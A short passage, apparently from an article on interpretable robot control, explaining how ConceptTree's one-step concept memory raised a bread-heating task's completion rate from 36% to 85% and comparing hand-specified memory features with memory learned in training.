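ConceptTree's memory is also short, holding only the concepts from the previous decision. It still raised the completion rate for heating bread from 36% to 85%, because the robot has to repeat some skills and the current picture doesn't always show which stage it has reached. A navigation tree could have a named memory too, with features such as "already tried the left-hand corridor" that an operator would understand at once. But engineers would have to work out in advance what the robot needs to remember, whereas Foo and colleagues left that to training.
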